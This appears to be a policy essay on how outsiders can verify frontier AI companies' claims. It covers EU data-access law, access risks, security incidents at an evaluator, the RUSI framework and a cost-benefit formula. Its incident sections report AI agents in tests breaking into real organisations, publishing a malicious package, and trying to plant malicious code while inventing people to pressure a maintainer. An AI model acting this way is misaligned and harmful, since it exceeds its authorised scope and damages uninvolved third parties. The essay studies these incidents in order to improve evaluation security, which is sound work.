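The EU's Digital Services Act already gives independent scientists a legal right of access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and TikTok. Researchers can request this data to study systemic risks, which include threats to elections, public health and children.

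A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who is paying for the work, has shown that the data will be safe, and needs the requested data for the project. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request.

The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides. Afterwards the researchers have to make their results public free of charge.

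This process addresses several problems evaluators have had at AI companies. Under it, the company doesn't choose the scientist, can't refuse access because it dislikes the question, and can't keep the conclusions private.

Enforcement has been slow. The right to request internal data became usable only in October 2025, so the early cases concerned a simpler duty to let researchers collect public data. The Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that month. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Anthropic was due to remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API about 14 months after launch. If a dispute over access to a frontier model took as long as the one with X, the model could be gone before anyone tested it, unless the law also required the company to keep a copy.

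### What an independent scientist can demand

No comparable right appears to exist for frontier models. A scientist who doubts a company's claim can apply for API credits, ask to become an evaluator under the Code of Practice, or try to join the Commission's pool of experts. Joining the pool could lead to access to the weights, but the Commission would choose the model and the question, and the scientist might never be able to publish the answer. The scientist can also take evidence to the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the panel doesn't have to act on it.

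The Digital Services Act might reach some AI products, because a chatbot that searches the web could count as a very large search engine if it has enough users in the EU. Researchers could then ask for data about how the service affects people. It is much less clear that they could ask for activations or a helpful-only model.

Lawmakers could write a similar right for frontier models, with a regulator vetting scientists and ruling on the company's objections. It would work best for existing records, such as test transcripts, incident logs and the number of times a company ran a benchmark before publishing its score. These are much like the data that platforms hold. Access to a working model is harder, because a scientist with a helpful-only version can produce new dangerous material. The regulator would probably have to require a supervised site or an enclave instead of a login.

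A right of access limited to systemic risks would also leave out many capability claims. It might let a scientist check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but probably not how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's own work. There is a decent case for that limit, since forcing a company to open its records is a serious step and giving Claude too much credit for a theorem puts nobody in danger. To check such claims, scientists would still depend on what the company chose to show them.

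## Weighing misuse and leaks against verification

A company, regulator or court deciding on a request for access has to weigh what outsiders might find out against what might go wrong. The risks are of several kinds, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. For example, a non-disclosure agreement may deter an evaluator who is thinking of joining a rival, but not a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights.

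### Five kinds of harm

| Harm | Mechanisms that add most to the risk | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Weight escrow; white-box testing on a copy outside the company | No |
| Misuse of a model without safeguards | Testing before release, especially with a helpful-only version | The developer can cut off access, but can't undo earlier misuse |
| Leaked hazardous findings | Testing before release; audits of safeguards | The developer can fix a weak filter, but nobody can recall a recipe for a weapon |
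| Lost trade secrets | Embedded evaluators; audits; legal inspections | No, though secrets lose value as rivals catch up |
| Tampering | Fine-tuning and other ways to change a model | Yes, if someone notices and a clean copy exists |

Ordinary API access adds very little to any of these risks. A rival could use it to train an imitation of a model on its answers, but the rival could also do that as a paying customer. Cryptographic proofs keep the weights hidden unless the software has a serious bug, and enclaves keep them hidden unless someone breaks the chip's protections.

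Stolen weights are worse than a stolen password to a helpful-only model, because a thief with the weights can run the model for years, while the password works only until the developer notices.

Tampering is probably the easiest harm to prevent. A developer can let testers retrain a separate copy of the model on its own servers and then delete that copy. Customers never use it, so a tester who corrupts it spoils only the test.

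Hazardous findings are harder to contain because producing them is often the purpose of the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can examine a developer's filters learn where those filters are weak, and this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked.

### Two security incidents at METR

The best-documented security incidents at an evaluator happened at METR in 2026. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet but required a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a bug in it silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to METR (2026).

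METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. The developer had also provided the credits for free, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

The key worked only for public models, so the attacker stole computing time but no secrets. A month earlier, METR (2026) had described fairly strict precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", only the people evaluating a model can see its outputs, and most services accept logins only from approved devices. The device rules did not protect a key on a researcher's personal server, but the separation between projects limited the damage because this researcher had no access to unreleased models.

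The second incident came closer to exposing confidential information. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords.

Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to read unpublished data. The database behind the viewer was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive models. The hackers probed the faulty page in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had found the bug. An independent security researcher found it and told METR, which paid a reward.

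*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a more serious breach in April, which did not involve evaluators. It relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord chat had been using Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview since the day the company announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from another company, to guess where to find the model.

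Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but a security executive thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Six more people at METR would add little to that number, although evaluators may get a more dangerous version of the model.

None of this reveals much about how often serious leaks happen. Nobody has published a count of all outside evaluations, an evaluator may never notice a theft, and one that does has little incentive to announce it. Hurel and colleagues cite AISI's figure of 30 models assessed over two years. Even if none of those assessments led to a serious leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be about 9.5% per model. It would take about 600 assessments without a leak to show that the rate was below 0.5%.

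### Tests that reached real targets

In 2026, outside tests also caused harm without any theft or malicious tester. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, provided a misconfigured test environment, and Claude used it to break into three other organisations' systems. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company, and Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces these break-ins to six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

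One of OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during a test at Irregular, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident there. Several developers used Irregular as a tester, so its mistakes affected all of them.

AISI's tests went wrong differently, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

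AISI's incident rate of about one run in 12 can't fairly be compared with the one in 23,500 in Anthropic's review, because AISI's figure comes from a single difficult challenge with an open connection, while Anthropic reviewed a huge variety of tests. Neither figure measures how often information leaks. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented most of these incidents, whereas a non-disclosure agreement would not have prevented any.

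### The developers' case for caution

A developer that lowers a model's safeguards for an outside tester depends on that tester's competence. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that Irregular's environment had a live internet connection, and the people whose systems Claude attacked had not agreed to take part in a test. A developer can reasonably want to inspect the environment first, even if that delays the evaluation.

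Evaluators also have far fewer people to defend their systems than AI developers do. After its two incidents, METR hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An attacker who can't get into Anthropic may try an evaluator instead. METR can at least afford better protection now. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

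Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and had resumed them, with conditions, by the end of August. By default, tests must run without internet access, and testers must check before each test that access is blocked. They should also have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run live. In early August, OpenAI (2026) said that it would review how it approves lowered safeguards and internet access for outside testers, and that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation.

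These conditions are sensible, but they can weaken the evidence. A model that can't download the tools a real attacker would use may look less capable than it is. Anthropic allows exceptions, which seems right as long as someone is watching the run and can stop it.

The developers' record somewhat weakens their case against outside access. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the biggest incident of the summer. The relevant risk is what outside access adds to the risk the company already accepts from its staff, contractors and customers.

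Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. This is weak evidence for deeper access, because companies volunteer for assessments they are comfortable with, and few have volunteered to open up their weights.

### The RUSI framework

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published Hurel and colleagues' framework for securing outside access. It lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction (learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one), manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work ends. The framework treats real-world attacks using a model as a possible result of these risks.

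Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. These are some of their ratings:

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
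| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. They rank queries and evaluation results among the least risky, but still rate results "high" for accidental exposure. METR's near miss in May, which involved unpublished evaluation data, supports that rating.

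The ratings don't separate the risk of a type of access from the risk that outside evaluators add. For instance, queries are rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but millions of customers can already query a released model, so a few more vetted testers would add little risk. The rating matters much more for an unreleased model.

The framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. For example, it recommends monitoring for unusual activity, a duty to report breaches, and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins to guard against stolen credentials. For dangerous capabilities, it recommends that testers report any they find to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and that contracts protect good-faith research.

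Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls. This doesn't fit the theft of METR's key very well. The developer could have offered a spending limit, but no developer could have secured a researcher's personal server, so evaluators need technical duties too.

The framework also focuses on people who exploit access or make mistakes with it. It mentions misbehaving models but mostly sets them aside. Two months later, models attacking real targets turned out to be a major risk of outside testing, so the framework needs a category for such attacks. Hurel and colleagues did expect to revise it as AI agents became more common.

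RUSI's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Hurel and colleagues explain that they want evaluations to go ahead without "unnecessary barriers". This is easier to defend than the literal recommendation, which is too strong because some tests aren't worth their risk, but someone still has to decide which barriers are necessary.

### A simple test for wider access

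A rough way to decide is to compare the harm that wider access would be expected to prevent with the harm it would be expected to cause. Wider access is worth its risk when:

p × Δd × H > Δq × L

Here p is the chance that the company's claim is false, and Δd is the added chance of finding that out. H is the harm averted by finding out, Δq is the added chance of a leak, and L is the harm a leak would do.

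Suppose a company claims that its model can't give serious help with a cyberattack, and there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. Ordinary testing would expose a false claim 60% of the time and deeper access would expose it 90% of the time, so Δd is 0.3. Deeper access also adds half a percentage point to the chance of a leak. The condition becomes:

0.1 × 0.3 × H > 0.005 × L, or L < 6H

If finding out would avert $1 billion of harm, wider access is worth its risk unless a leak would do more than $6 billion of harm. All these numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with different ones:

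| Change to the example | Access is worth its risk while L is below |
|---|---|
| None | 6H |
| The claim is more doubtful (p = 0.3) | 18H |
| The claim is more credible (p = 0.02) | 1.2H |
| Deeper access reveals little more (Δd = 0.05) | 1H |
| The tester has poor security (Δq = 0.05) | 0.6H |
| The tester works on the developer's premises (Δd = 0.28, Δq = 0.001) | 28H |

In the last row, the tester gives up a little detection for a much lower risk of a leak, which is a good trade. A developer that finds a request too dangerous should therefore look for a safer way to run the test before refusing.

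Each part of a request is also worth assessing separately. Suppose that API access to a helpful-only model would add 0.25 to the chance of exposing a false claim and 0.002 to the chance of a leak. Sending the tester a copy of the weights as well would add another 0.05 to the chance of exposure and 0.02 to the chance of a leak. With p still at 0.1, the whole package is worth its risk while L is below about 1.4H. The API access alone is worth its risk up to 12.5H, and the copy only up to 0.25H. If L and H are equal, the package passes even though the tester should not get the copy.

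For claims that a model *can't* do something dangerous, the basic formula can be too pessimistic about access. If the claim is true, a thief gets a valuable product but not the dangerous ability. The worst misuse can happen only if the claim is false, so the expected harm from a leak also has to be multiplied by p, which then cancels out:

Δd × H > Δq × L

L now means the harm from leaking a model that really is dangerous. With the original values, access is worth the risk if L is below 60H. A developer that is almost certain its model is harmless therefore can't use that confidence to argue that testing isn't worth the risk of misuse. It can still object that a leak would reveal trade secrets, which are valuable whether or not the claim is true.

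In the formula, H assumes that someone acts on the finding, but a company could redact it for commercial reasons or release the model anyway. If the chance of action is 50%, the benefit is half as large. The formula also omits the cost of the test, the harm from a false alarm and the benefit of confirming a true claim, which might let a hospital or a government use a model with more confidence.

Checks can also change p if companies expect them. A company that knows outsiders will examine its evidence is less likely to exaggerate, so a good programme may find few false claims because it works. Judging the programme only by the number of false claims it finds would undervalue it.

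The developer suffers much of the harm from a leaked trade secret, while the public gets most of the benefit from exposing a false safety claim. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore refuse some tests that are worthwhile for society. An evaluator may have the opposite bias, because it gains from access and would suffer only part of the harm from a leak.

The biggest practical problem is estimating Δq. Public evidence isn't enough to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk, and in the example that difference moves the threshold from 6H to 0.6H. A decision that stays the same at both values is fairly safe. If it changes, it makes sense to start with a less risky form of access, because the developer can widen access later but can't take back leaked weights.

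### The mechanisms compared

The choice of mechanism has to start with the claim, because even the cheapest or safest mechanism is useless if it can't test that claim.

| Mechanism | Claims it can best verify | Main assets exposed | Cost | Maturity in December 2026 | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | A released model can do something | Little beyond what customers can see | From under $1,000 to tens of thousands of dollars per study | Routine | The model and its filters did not change during the study |
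| Testing before release | A model lacks a dangerous ability; safeguards hold | Models without safeguards; hazardous findings | Days to weeks of expert work, plus the developer's support | Established, but often rushed | The developer's account of training; the tested version matches the released one |
| Secure enclave | A model's score on secret questions | Weights and questions, if the protections fail | Under 5% slower computing, plus time to agree on the code | Two trials on small models | The chip; the developer loaded the right model |
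| Proof of inference | Which weights produced an answer | The tester's questions | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time | Prototype for short requests | The checking software; the quality of the test |
| Weight escrow | An old result; the state of a model at the time of an incident | A second copy of the weights | About $4,000 a week to run a 400-billion-weight model, plus security | No known deposit by a frontier developer | The custodian; the deposit matches the public model |
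| Supervised research facility | What happens inside a model | Internals and hazardous outputs | Computing, guards and expert reviewers | Proven for census data, but not for frontier models | Whoever chooses the visitors and reviews their results |
| Embedded evaluators | Claims about internal use, unreleased models and company procedures | Trade secrets and internal records | Months of work by several experts | Short visits and a few new programmes | The completeness of the records; the evaluators' judgment where evidence is secret |
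| Audit | A company's practices meet a stated standard | From one model to the whole company, depending on the assurance level | $300,000 to several million dollars a year | Mostly limited assurance; higher levels largely untried | The auditor's independence; anything outside the samples |
| EU inspection | A company's claims about its compliance and serious risks | Potentially everything employees can access | No published figure | Detailed rules since August 2026, but no announced use | The Commission, which may not publish its findings |
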